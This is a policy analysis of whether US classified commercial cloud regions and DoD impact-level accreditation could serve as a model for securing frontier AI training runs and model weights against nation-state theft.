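# Classified government cloud regions as a model for secure frontier AI training

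## What a classified cloud region is and why AI developers might want one

A classified cloud region is a group of data centres that a commercial cloud company runs for the US government. It has no connection to the internet and is officially approved to hold Secret or Top Secret information. Amazon and Microsoft both operate such regions. An intelligence analyst can rent storage and computing power there through much the same software that a retailer uses on the public cloud, but the machines are in a separate building, on a separate network, and maintained by cleared staff. Companies that train the most advanced AI models may soon need commercial data centres designed to keep foreign intelligence services out, and writers on AI security have taken an interest in classified regions because they are the closest thing to that now in operation.

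### Regions, classification and accreditation

Cloud companies rent out computers in data centres, which they group into regions. The data centres in a region are close enough to work as one unit, and each region is independent enough to keep running when others fail. Customers who share this equipment are called tenants, and the provider uses software, and sometimes separate hardware, to keep them from reaching each other's data. A public region may serve thousands of tenants, including direct competitors, while a classified region serves government agencies and their contractors.

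The government grades its information by the harm that disclosure would do. Most of it is Unclassified, though some of that still needs careful handling. Information is Secret if its disclosure could cause "serious damage" to national security, according to Knox Systems' *IL5 vs IL6*, a vendor's guide to the defence department's cloud rules. It is Top Secret if disclosure could cause exceptionally grave damage. Some intelligence is further restricted as sensitive compartmented information (SCI). Only people whom an agency has admitted to the particular compartment may see it, and they work on it in a SCIF, a room or building that meets the intelligence agencies' construction rules. These grades apply to information that the government owns, produces or controls. A private company's AI model does not become Secret by being valuable, so a classified region could offer its developer the protective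 measures but not the classification itself.

The most visible of those measures is the air gap, the absence of any network connection between the protected system and outside networks. Staff bring in data and software on drives or send them through guarded transfer points, where each file is inspected. Another measure is accreditation, in which inspectors compare a building or computer system with a written standard and an official accepts whatever risk remains. The Department of Defense grades cloud services by impact level, and Impact Level 6 (IL6) covers information up to Secret. Accreditation shows that the provider met the standard, but not that the standard is strong enough against a particular attacker.

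### What there is to steal

A frontier training run trains a model at or near the most capable level of its time. It takes place in what Guo and Tomlinson (2026) call an AI data centre in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST. The owners of such a facility build it to train and run models, and pack it with specialised chips joined by very fast links. The run produces the model's weights, a set of numbers that anyone with a copy can use to run the model.

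*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the policy research organisation RAND, explains why protecting the weights should come first. The weights concentrate all the costly ingredients of training in one file. The report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that a thief with the weights would pay less than half a cent to generate about 750 words. These figures are old now, but the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it makes theft attractive. Apart from computing power, the thief needs only the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, and may be able to infer that from the weights.

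Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* (Grunewald and Brass Gershovich, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) points out that nobody can memorise a file of several terabytes or pass it on in conversation, and that moving one covertly is hard. By contrast, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the RAND study, describes the know-how behind a model as scattered across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads. This know-how is valuable. The paper notes that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. An engineer could memorise a training method and walk out of an air-gapped building with it. A secure data centre would therefore protect the weights much better than the ideas.

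Protecting the training run also doesn't protect the weights afterward. RAND distinguished between training, research on the finished model, use within the company, public access over the internet, and installation at a customer's site. A classified region might cover the first few of these. A developer that wants to sell online access to its model must put a copy of the weights on machines that answer the public's requests, and RAND thought that doing this at the highest level of security would require more research.

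That level is the highest on RAND's scale, SL1 to SL5, which ranks systems by the attackers they should stop. An SL1 system should stop an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, and an SL2 system a capable professional with several weeks and $10,000. SL3 covers ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider. An SL4 system should stop most standard operations by leading state agencies, with on the order of 100 people, a year and $10 million. SL5 covers the few operations that the most capable states rank highest, in which about 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge work for years with up to $1 billion. For SL5, RAND requires only that one could "plausibly" claim the system would thwart most such operations.

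The experts RAND interviewed agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Its SL5 requirements include protection equivalent to that for Top Secret and SCI material, so AI developers seeking SL5 might look to sites that already have such protection.

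Developers do not publish a rating, so how far they are from that level is largely guesswork. In *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4.

### Why the idea arises

A developer that pays for protection against states gets only part of the benefit. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, gives the example of a foreign power that plants a hidden flaw in an AI system for use in wartime, which would not reduce the company's peacetime profits. Competition adds to the problem, because a firm that spends heavily on security and slows its researchers down to do it falls behind rivals that do not. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich also expect private firms to underinvest because they get only part of the benefit. This agreement is weaker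 evidence than it looks, since the sources overlap. Brass Gershovich also led the RAND sequel, and the IFP essay describes the SL scale as its writers' own work. Still, the argument is standard economics and does not depend on their agreement.

Developers could reduce the cost of keeping a state out by sharing a site, because much of that cost is fixed. The perimeter, guard force, vetting office, accreditation paperwork and counterintelligence team cost roughly the same whether the building holds ten thousand chips or a hundred thousand. If F is that fixed cost and v is the cost of each megawatt of protected computing, a developer that builds Q megawatts alone pays F + vQ. If n developers share the site and each takes Q megawatts, each pays F/n + vQ. With four developers, each would save three quarters of F, and because all would carry the same security burden, none would fall behind the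 others by being careful. The saving matters more when F is large relative to vQ, and some protective measures, such as shielding for each rack, grow with the number of chips and so belong in v. IFP estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars but does not divide that between fixed and variable costs. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich note that building security in from the start is also simpler and cheaper than adding it to a finished data centre.

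The government already pays commercial firms to carry costs of the F kind, and the arrangement is spreading to AI hardware. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and the defence contractor Leidos will run CoreWeave's cloud inside SCIF-accredited data centres for American intelligence and defence customers. Amazon has announced an expansion of its own government regions for AI work. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, from July 2025, has an item headed "Build High-Security Data Centers for Military and Intelligence Community Usage". *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* (GovCIO Media) quotes the plan's requirement that these data centres "must be resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors". These are the SL5 attackers,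 but the heading leaves out private companies training commercial models.

### The argument in six premises

Under the proposal, competing frontier developers would train their models in classified regions or in something modelled on them. This is a good plan only if six things are true.

1. **The regions would resist the attackers that frontier developers face.** On RAND's scale these are the state operations of SL4 and SL5. The rules for classified systems grew up around documents, messages and databases, whereas a training run keeps a multi-terabyte secret in constant use across thousands of chips.
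2. **Private developers could lawfully use them.** Classified regions exist for government work. A company training a model for sale would need some legal route in, and so would its researchers, not all of whom are US citizens.
3. **Developers could do frontier training inside them.** Researchers change code continually, bring in new data and repair failures while a run is under way. They would have to do all of it across an air gap.
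4. **Rival developers could share them.** Each would need assurance that the others could not see its weights or methods. It would need the same assurance about the host, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google all build AI models of their own.
5. **Cloud companies could make them large enough.** Grunewald and Brass Gershovich describe frontier clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, and the regions would have to match whatever size the frontier has reached by the time they open.
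6. **The cost would be acceptable.** That includes the money, whoever pays it, and also the delay and lost convenience that a developer would feel every day.

The plan needs all six premises to hold. Even a perfectly secure region would be useless to developers if they could not enter it or if it were too small. Some of the premises also affect each other. The saving from fixed costs appears only if rivals share the region, so the sixth premise depends on the fourth. A larger site is harder to secure because it has more staff, suppliers and equipment to watch.

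### Three meanings of "template"

Using classified regions as a template can mean three rather different projects, and how much each premise matters depends on which one someone has in mind.

The most literal option is to train inside an existing region. A developer would become another tenant of a region such as Amazon's Secret region, alongside the agencies already there. Every premise then applies in full, and the fifth applies to the computing power already installed or on order.

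A more ambitious project is to build new regions under the same accreditation, standards and inspectors, but designed for AI training from the start. The CoreWeave and Leidos venture resembles this, though its customers are government agencies. IFP has proposed a variant in which the government owns the sites and runs them through public-private partnerships, as the Department of Energy does with its national laboratories. IFP holds that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier systems and defend them against the most capable states. It offers no survey of classified sites to support this, and it also asks for a study of which government and commercial buildings might be worth converting. Its plan begins with small pilot sites that would run finished models, leaving large-scale training for later. The size of new regions would depend on construction, power and chips. The legal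 question would remain, because someone in government would still have to sponsor and accredit each site.

The third project is to copy the standards in private data centres, with little or no government involvement. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains draft rules of this kind, under which a company's own security chief would accredit the building, and the *SL5 Control Catalog* uses IL6 as its starting point. Copying the standards would still involve redesign. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, recommends adapting existing federal controls to training clusters, because conventional defences concentrate on traffic entering and leaving a data centre, while a cluster's heaviest traffic runs between its own machines. A developer that copied the standards would not need permission to enter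 the building or have to share it with a rival. But it would bear all of F itself, and it would lack the government's clearance investigations and counterintelligence services unless an agency agreed to help.

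## The Secret and Top Secret regions of Amazon, Microsoft and their rivals

Amazon built the first classified region for the CIA, and it began serving US intelligence agencies in 2014. Microsoft and Oracle have since opened their own regions, and Google also competes for classified work. The companies publish a fair amount about how the regions work and which AI models run in them, but very little about their size.

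### The CIA's contract and Amazon's regions

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, opened GovCloud, a separate cloud for government customers, on 16 August 2011. It was built for sensitive unclassified work, such as handling data under arms-export controls. AWS (2026) describes it as physically isolated and run only by US citizens on US soil, but it is not air-gapped and does not accept classified data.

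In June 2012 the CIA asked for bids on a contract called Commercial Cloud Services (C2S). The winner would install a copy of its existing public cloud on government premises, modify it where necessary, and run it, according to *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013), a ruling by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The CIA chose Amazon in February 2013. IBM's evaluated price was $93.9 million against Amazon's $148.1 million, but the CIA judged Amazon's technical proposal far stronger. IBM protested to the GAO, which hears complaints about federal contract awards, and the GAO partly agreed with it. Amazon then sued, and in *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States* (2013) Judge Wheeler found that IBM had never had a chance of winning and let the award stand.

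The $600 million that press accounts usually give as the value of the C2S contract was the most the agencies could order in the first few years. The guaranteed minimum in Amazon's proposal was $25 million, so most of the revenue depended on agencies choosing to use the cloud.

Fortune's *Intelligence community loves its new Amazon cloud* (2015) reported that service began in August 2014, about eighteen months after the award, and that seventeen agencies could use it. Jason Hess, a security manager at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which moved in first, argued that one shared set of infrastructure was simpler than many older data centres and so easier to protect. The same argument favours rival AI developers sharing a site. In both cases, though, an intruder who got past the common defences would be close to everyone's secrets.

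AWS added a Secret region in November 2017, also under C2S, according to Nextgov's *Amazon Web Services Announces Secret Cloud Region For CIA* (2017). Agencies outside the intelligence community could use it if they had their own contracts and Secret-level network access. AWS later added western regions at both the Secret and Top Secret levels. Nextgov's *AWS launches second secret cloud region for defense, intel customers* covered the plan for the newest, Secret-West, and AWS announced its launch at its 2025 re:Invent conference.

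| Provider | Region | Opened | Information it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | GovCloud (US-West) | August 2011 | Sensitive unclassified |
| AWS | Top Secret-East | 2014 | Top Secret |
| AWS | Secret-East | November 2017 | Secret |
| AWS | GovCloud (US-East) | 2018 | Sensitive unclassified |
| AWS | Top Secret-West | December 2021 | Top Secret |
| AWS | Secret-West | 2025 | Secret |
| Microsoft | Azure Government Secret (three regions) | Before August 2021 | Secret |
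| Microsoft | Azure Government Top Secret (several regions) | August 2021 | Top Secret |
| Oracle | National Security Regions | By 2026 | Secret and Top Secret |

In November 2020, the CIA announced the awards for Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E), a contract with several companies that replaced C2S. According to Washington Technology's *CIA makes awards for intelligence community's next massive cloud contract* (2020), Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle would compete for orders over fifteen years. Procurement documents estimated the contract's value at "tens of billions" of dollars, but the CIA never disclosed a ceiling and would not name the winners. Four of the companies confirmed their awards to the trade press, as C4ISRNET's *CIA awards intel community's cloud contract to several vendors* (2020) reported, while Google's inclusion was based on another outlet's report.

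In June 2026, almost twelve years after the first region opened, AWS offered the agencies $1 billion in incentives to cover the cost of migrating. PYMNTS's *AWS Spending Billions on Public Cloud and AI Efforts* (2026) noted that the agencies still ran many workloads on their own systems.

### Microsoft, Oracle and Google

Microsoft sells four versions of its Azure cloud: the public one, Azure Government for unclassified government work, Azure Government Secret and Azure Government Top Secret. Microsoft's *Azure Government Secret accredited at DoD IL6* announced a third Secret region, with all three more than 500 miles apart so that applications could keep running through a disaster. The Top Secret version became generally available in August 2021, according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Azure Government Top Secret* (2021). By then the intelligence agencies had authorised its infrastructure under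 ICD 503, their directive on accrediting computer systems. Its buildings met ICD 705, the directive on SCIFs, according to Microsoft's *Azure Government Top Secret now generally available for US national security missions*.

Microsoft had won its place on C2E nine months before that launch, so a company could hold the contract before its Top Secret regions were generally available. A new host for AI training would probably also have to win a contract and pass inspection as separate steps.

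Oracle offers classified regions, which it calls National Security Regions, at both Secret and Top Secret. It has said that it operates ten regions for the US government and its customers, as quoted in Edwards (2026), *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*. That count includes regions for unclassified work, so the number of classified regions is smaller, and Oracle does not list it separately. Google offers Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud that can run on equipment at the customer's own site with no connection to Google or the internet.

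### Who runs a region and how customers reach it

Ownership of the buildings varies. C2S put Amazon's machines on government premises. The Intelligence Community's *Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E) Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Statement of Work* (2020), which set out draft requirements for C2S's successor, allowed sites on or off government land and let the government supply buildings and equipment. The cloud company runs the machines in all of these arrangements.

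AWS divides each of its Top Secret regions into several availability zones, which are groups of data centres in separate facilities with their own power and networking. A customer can keep copies of a database in two zones and carry on if one fails. This design suits an intelligence database better than a large training run, because the chips in a training run exchange data constantly and work best close together.

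The staff who run these regions are cleared US citizens. AWS staffs its Top Secret cloud with them around the clock, and Oracle manages its regions from dedicated operations centres that only cleared personnel may enter. Clearance alone is not enough, because a cloud administrator can often access more than any single customer can. The C2E draft therefore called for each provider to run an insider-threat programme jointly with the government, monitoring the provider's administrators as well as users. The government could keep parts of that programme to itself. An AI developer in such a region would benefit from this monitoring but would have to accept not seeing all of it.

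An agency already on one of the government's classified networks can reach Azure Government Secret directly from it. Other customers lease a private line through a telecoms provider or connect their own network directly to Microsoft's equipment at a connection site. AWS sells a similar dedicated line called Direct Connect, and its new Secret Cloud for Industry uses private lines to defence contractors' secure sites. Approved firms without their own classified room can use one belonging to Westway Services Group, an AWS partner, which has a government-approved connection to the Top Secret cloud.

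The air gap separates a region from the internet but leaves it connected to classified networks and to many cleared users elsewhere. Anyone defending model weights there would also have to consider those users.

### How software gets in, and what arrives late

Developers usually write and test software for a classified region in an unclassified cloud, where they have the internet and their usual tools, and then move the finished version up to the classified network. Microsoft calls this building low and deploying high. The software passes through a cross-domain solution, a guarded connection between networks of different classification. AWS sells one called Diode, named after the electronic part that passes current in only one direction.

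The cloud company must also bring in its own services, which the government reviews before agencies may use them. Under the C2E draft, the CIA or an agency it designated would decide which services to assess first. It would weigh how much the mission needed a service, how complete the paperwork was, how many customers wanted it, and whether the company had enough cleared people to install and maintain it. A service with nothing wrong with it can therefore be delayed because the company's cleared staff are busy.

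Service counts give some idea of the delay. Azure Government Secret had just over 35 services when Microsoft announced the third region, and 73 by August 2021, when Microsoft's Top Secret cloud opened with just over 60. Oracle says it keeps its classified regions at technical parity with its commercial cloud, but it also says on the same web page that government regions get each service after certification and never get some specialised or incompatible ones.

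Code from other companies is a harder problem. The CIA originally wanted the C2S contractor to certify that it would ensure all the software it provided was free of viruses. During final negotiations, Amazon got this narrowed to software it had developed itself. The GAO thought the CIA had relaxed a material requirement for only one bidder, but Wheeler sided with the CIA, which considered the clause redundant. Amazon had still declined to guarantee other people's code, and a training run uses a great deal of such code, much of it open-source and frequently updated.

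Existing procedures are designed for valuable material that enters a classified region and stays there. A frontier developer that meant to sell access to its model would have to train it in the classified region and then move the weights out to a less restricted system. A one-way device that only lets data in doesn't help with that, and a thief might use any approved route out.

### AI models in the classified regions

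Microsoft was the first to announce a large language model in these regions. Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, reported in May that the company had placed a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 in an air-gapped cloud for the intelligence agencies. The work took eighteen months and included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa. The model could read files that an analyst gave it but did not learn from them, so that one agency's secrets could not later surface in an answer to somebody else. The service was already live, and about 10,000 people could in theory have used it, but the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it.

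AWS followed with Bedrock, a service through which customers use finished models from several developers. According to AWS News' *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the AWS Top Secret* (2025), Bedrock launched in the Top Secret cloud on 13 January 2025 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an Amazon model for indexing text, and it does not share customers' content with the model's developer. In November 2025 Bedrock reached the Secret-East region with Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5, Amazon Nova Lite and Amazon's text-indexing model (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock is now available*, 2025).

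The delay between public release and arrival in a classified region seems to be shrinking. It was about fourteen months for GPT-4, seven for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two for Sonnet 4.5. However, three cases from two companies are weak evidence of a trend, and the Sonnet 4.5 case was a special government version.

The unclassified government cloud is still well ahead of the classified regions. GovCloud offers more than 20 models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and other developers, and on 1 September 2026 AWS (2026) added Claude Fable 5.1, which it described as Anthropic's most capable frontier model. The classified list has probably grown since November 2025. In May 2026 the Department of Defense signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and SpaceX, to put advanced AI on networks at IL6 and at a more restricted level it calls IL7. Edwards describes the agreements as commitments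 to supply resources for this, but they don't establish which models are running on those networks today.

### Running a model and training one

All of these announcements concern inference, or running a finished model to answer requests. The developer trains the model elsewhere, and someone carries a copy of the weights into the region. Each copy needs only enough chips to hold the model and serve its users, and different copies can sit in different buildings because they do not need to communicate.

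A large training run needs its chips in one tightly linked cluster. Some classified regions already offer training on a smaller scale. Oracle advertises tools that let customers build or train their own models, and Microsoft's Secret regions include high-performance computing for machine learning. Neither company says how large the clusters behind these services are, and none of the providers has announced a frontier training run in a classified region.

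The regions had to handle large jobs from the start. One of the scenarios the CIA used to price its 2012 bids called for clusters of thousands of ordinary servers to process 100 terabytes of data in parallel. But the software in that scenario, MapReduce, splits a job into pieces that separate machines can process with little communication, and it reruns any piece that fails, so experience with such jobs only partly applies to AI training.

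Microsoft's Iowa machine is the closest precedent. It suggests that a company can put an AI supercomputer built for commercial work behind an air gap in about a year and a half. Microsoft gave no figure for the machine's size, and its purpose was still inference.

Amazon has announced an expansion of up to $50 billion across its GovCloud, Secret and Top Secret regions, with construction to begin in 2026. It plans to provide SageMaker, its service for training and customising models, along with its own Trainium chips and Nvidia hardware. The announcement does not identify the accelerators already in these regions.

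### The nuclear security agency's cloud

Besides Secret and Top Secret information, a commercial cloud may hold Restricted Data, which covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material. Congress created this category in the Atomic Energy Act, whereas presidents set the ordinary grades by executive order. Restricted Data also has its own rules and clearances.

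On 30 June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, announced a cloud for Secret/Restricted Data in collaboration with AWS. NNSA (2026) called it the first cloud environment with enterprise authorisation for such data, which covers use across the agency. It will connect the agency's laboratories, plants and other sites, which will use it for engineering, simulation and data analysis. It will also host the agency's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to apply AI to scientific research.

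The agency says that its design and production sites will share tools in this cloud while keeping the boundaries between them. This is a modest precedent for a shared AI site, since the sites all answer to one agency and are not commercial rivals. It is better evidence that officials with unusually strict rules can be persuaded to accept a commercial cloud. The agency did not say whether AWS built new data centres or set aside part of an existing region.

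### What the companies keep to themselves

The public record covers dates, accreditations and the number of services well, but it is much worse on physical facts. Defense One's *Amazon Offers 2nd Air-Gapped Cloud For Top-Secret Data* (2021) reported that when AWS opened its second Top Secret region, the company said only that it was over 1,000 miles from the first, which is in northern Virginia. Microsoft gives the minimum distance between its Secret regions but no addresses.

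None of the providers discloses the power supply, the number of accelerators or the share of machines already in use in its classified regions. Some of this secrecy is presumably for security, since a foreign intelligence service that knew the addresses could begin watching the sites and approaching their staff. An AI developer would have to get the figures privately from the provider, and anyone else has to estimate a region's size from construction plans and budgets.

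## What the impact levels certify and what they leave open

Cloud companies disclose little about the machines in their classified regions, but most of the rules for those machines are public. In the defence department, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) writes the rules and decides which clouds satisfy them. In 2024 it replaced its single Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide with one guide for cloud companies and another for their customers, a split described by Schellman, a firm that assesses cloud services. The guide for companies, DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), defines the impact levels.

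### The four levels

An impact level is based on how sensitive information is and how much harm would follow if someone disclosed it, altered it or made it unavailable. The four levels are numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6. According to Compass IT Compliance's *Understanding DoD Impact Levels for Cloud Security*, Level 3 became part of Level 4, and there is no Level 1 because public data without security concerns needs no category.

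In the table, "controlled unclassified information" means unclassified information that law or policy requires agencies to handle carefully. National security systems are government computer systems for intelligence, military command and similar work. Background investigations range from Tier 1, the least extensive, to Tier 5, which is used for Top Secret clearances.

| Level | Information | Separation from other customers | Cloud company's staff |
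|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information, and some nonpublic information whose disclosure would do limited harm | Ordinary cloud practice; members of the public may be tenants | Any nationality; Tier 1 |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information | Strong virtual separation | US persons (citizens, permanent residents and some others); Tier 2 |
| IL5 | More sensitive controlled information; unclassified national security systems | Physical separation from tenants outside the federal government | US persons; Tier 2, or Tier 4 with access to customer data |
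| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | Dedicated, closed infrastructure in an approved building | US citizens only; Tier 3, or Tier 5 for the most sensitive posts |

At IL6 the cloud company must dedicate the whole infrastructure to Secret work, including the systems it uses to manage the machines. Customers reach it over SIPRNet, the department's Secret network, or over other approved circuits. Within that infrastructure, DISA accepts virtual separation between Secret missions, which means that software keeps them apart on shared machines, rather than requiring physical separation on different machines. Two agencies can therefore share a server, and so could two AI developers if both were admitted, because IL6 does not by itself give a customer its own hardware.

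A developer's weights are not controlled unclassified information, because DISA excludes anything that a private body holds in its own systems and did not get from the government. An IL6 region could still hold them, since DISA allows nonpublic unclassified data there as well as Secret data. The restriction on customers is harder to meet, because IL6 regions serve only defence components, other federal agencies on Secret networks, and contractors running a Secret system for the department. A developer would have to qualify as one of those contractors.

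### What officials mean by IL7

The War Department's release on the May 2026 AI agreements, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, uses a fifth label, IL7, without defining it. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) describes IL7 as a level for highly restricted data, while *US Department of War Signs AI Agreements With 7 Top Tech Companies*, from the cryptocurrency news site BeInCrypto, equates it with Top Secret.

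DISA's guide doesn't define IL7, because it stops at Secret and leaves missions above that to other policies. Oracle, which signed one of the agreements, says its government clouds cover Levels 2, 4, 5 and 6, and lists Top Secret and special access programmes (which restrict access more tightly than classification alone) separately, as Edwards reported. IL7 is therefore probably an informal name for networks above Secret, though it is unclear whether it means Top Secret alone. A developer offered space at "IL7" would have no DISA requirements for that level to review beforehand.

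### How IL6 is put together

All the levels draw on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. A control is a requirement for an organisation. PS-3, for example, requires it to screen people before giving them access to a system. Many controls contain blanks to fill in, called parameters, such as how often to screen people again. A baseline is a selection of controls, and an overlay adds to or adjusts a baseline for a particular kind of system.

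IL6 stacks four of these selections:

1. **FedRAMP High.** FedRAMP is the government-wide programme for assessing commercial clouds, and High is its most demanding baseline. It does not cover classified information.
2. **CNSSI 1253.** This instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems sets controls for national security systems. It rates confidentiality, integrity and availability separately. IL6 uses the high rating for the first two and leaves the third open, which DISA writes as "HHx".
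3. **The Classified Information Overlay.** This adds controls for systems that hold classified information.
4. **FedRAMP+.** These are the defence department's own additions, together with its values for the blanks.

According to the *SL5 Control Catalog*, the later layer prevails where two disagree. The screening control shows how the layers work together. NIST calls for screening people, FedRAMP's guidance leaves the type of investigation to the customer, and DISA specifies it for defence customers, setting Tier 3 as the minimum at IL6.

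The impact levels leave the availability rating open, and DISA expects customers to put any special uptime needs into their contracts. An AI training run that stalls whenever a link or chip fails would have such needs, so the developer would have to negotiate repair times itself.

FedRAMP, the bottom layer, is also changing. In June 2026 its *Propelling Change* announced that a new route to approval, called 20x, was open to cloud companies generally. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explained that FedRAMP now issues a "certification" instead of an authorization, and that High has become Class D. Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* reported that FedRAMP will stop taking applications on the older route, Rev5, in June 2027 and plans to end existing Rev5 authorizations by the end of 2028. DISA's 2025 guide still uses the old names, and a region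 planned now would probably have to qualify under rules that DISA has yet to restate.

The IL6 label may still cover different sets of controls. In a 2025 copy of DISA's list of authorized clouds, published on the DoD Cyber Exchange, Microsoft's Azure IL6 service and Oracle's National Security Regions appear as "IL6 high", while Amazon's Secret Region and a second Microsoft Secret region appear as "IL6 moderate". The most likely explanation is that DISA had approved the two moderate regions on the older Moderate baseline. It gave existing IL5 and IL6 services until the end of 2025 to meet its updated requirements, so the difference may have since disappeared. Google's IL6 entry in the same copy allowed only testing, not operational use.

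### The Top Secret side

For work above Secret, DISA refers customers to the intelligence community, which approves its own clouds. It relies mainly on two directives, ICD 503 for the computer system and ICD 705 for the building.

Under ICD 503, which has no numbered levels, an official in an intelligence agency assesses a system and accepts or refuses the risk of running it. CNSSI 1253 still applies because intelligence systems are national security systems, so much of the underlying list of controls is the same as at IL6. The directive also covers systems below Top Secret. AWS says its Secret region meets both IL6 and ICD 503, which allows it to serve defence and intelligence customers from the same machines.

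The physical rules differ more. For an IL6 cloud on its own premises, the defence department requires a secure room approved for open storage, where classified material can be left out rather than locked in a safe. ICD 705 goes further. Thiergart and colleagues, whose SL5 draft borrows from it, list detailed specifications for walls and perimeters, intrusion alarms, access control and soundproofing. The directive also covers TEMPEST countermeasures, which stop eavesdroppers from reconstructing data from the faint electrical and radio signals equipment gives off. Layers of protection outside the room should raise the chance of detecting an intruder before he reaches it.

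ICD 705 accreditation covers the room but not the software running inside it. A Top Secret region needs approval for both, so a developer that copied only the building rules would miss the software requirements.

### From assessment to authority to operate

A cloud company needs a sponsor in the defence department to get an authorization at IL4 or above. For IL6, it also needs a facility clearance for its building from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which can grant one only when a contract for classified work is in place. This makes the process circular, because procurement rules normally require the provisional authorization before the contract.

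DISA concedes that a newcomer cannot follow that order. The newcomer can instead build the cloud on government premises, where it needs the authorization only before operational use, or get a waiver from the department's chief information officer. Companies that already have a cleared region avoid the problem, which gives Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle an advantage over any new host.

The company then hires an independent assessor accredited under FedRAMP, who checks the controls and writes a security assessment report. If the region is on private land, DISA and DCSA review the report together. If it is on government land, the defence component's own assessors do the assessment.

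DISA's authorizing official then grants or refuses the provisional authorization, which DISA defines as an acknowledgement of risk. Each authorization covers one cloud service, so Amazon's authorization for its Secret region doesn't extend to Amazon's other services or to the building itself.

Each customer must then get an authority to operate for its own system from an official in its own part of the department. Before signing, that official reads DISA's file, considers the remaining risks and may demand extra measures, called compensating controls. The official can rely on DISA's findings for the parts the cloud company runs. The customer's system inherits the cloud company's controls, which saves much repeated work, but it also inherits any failure to comply with them.

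After that, monitoring continues for as long as the service runs. The cloud company scans for vulnerabilities every month and undergoes a new assessment every year. It must give 30 days' notice of any significant change and have the result independently assessed. It must also give six months' notice of a possible change in ownership. DISA can revoke the authorization of a company that makes a risky change without approval, though it describes revocation as an extreme measure.

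It is much harder to say how long the earlier steps take, because DISA's guide gives no typical duration for an assessment, a provisional authorization or an authority to operate. The only minimum it gives is three months for a side procedure, in which the National Security Agency (NSA) evaluates a cloud company's system for managing encryption keys. Amazon's first region took eighteen months, including the time to build it.

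The department wants to speed up authorization. GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway* reported that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, is overhauling the authority-to-operate process and the risk management framework behind it. She wants to replace periodic checks with continuous monitoring.

### A training cluster in an IL6 region

Suppose a defence component hires an AI developer to train a model in an existing IL6 region. The developer rents the region as infrastructure, so the cloud company supplies machines, storage and networking, and the developer installs everything else. (Infrastructure was the only service type listed for Amazon's Secret Region in the 2025 copy.) The developer runs the cluster on the component's behalf, and the component's official must grant the authority to operate.

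DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), the guide for customers, makes an infrastructure customer responsible for the operating systems, applications, login services and network security devices that it runs on the rented machines.

| Area | Inherited from the cloud company | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Approved rooms, guards, alarms and entry records | Any site from which its researchers connect |
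| People | Cleared US citizens as administrators | Clearances and access rights for its own staff |
| Computing | Servers, storage, physical network, and the software that divides servers among customers | Operating systems, chip drivers, job scheduler, training code and open-source packages |
| Separation | Barriers between tenants | Design of its own virtual network, and any extra access controls |
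| Encryption | Storage that supports encryption, and possibly a key service | Encrypting saved copies of the model and data in transit; control of the keys |
| Accounts | Login tokens for the company's administrators | Its own users' privileges |
| Monitoring | Scans and yearly assessments of the company's layer | The same for everything the developer installed |
| Uptime | Whatever the FedRAMP baseline covers | Contract terms for anything more |

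DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2025) requires the developer to set up access to the customer portal so that each user has only the privileges the job needs. According to the version on cyber.trackr.live, a site that republishes DISA's requirements, the developer must also appoint particular people to write the rules for the root account, the master login that controls the rented network.

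The main attraction of the arrangement is that the developer inherits the controls that are expensive and slow to build. But the developer is still responsible for the part of the system that changes most often and handles the weights directly. If an attacker slipped malicious code into an open-source package that the training software used, that code would run inside the developer's own boundary, which the provisional authorization does not cover.

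The inheritance may also be incomplete. DISA authorized the region as it stood when it was assessed. Adding a large block of AI chips with its own high-speed network would probably count as a significant change and require notice, review and a new assessment before anyone could rely on it. If the component wanted the cluster on a military base, the company's existing authorization would not carry over directly. Some of it would need to be reassessed, and DISA would hold the customer responsible for the hardware.

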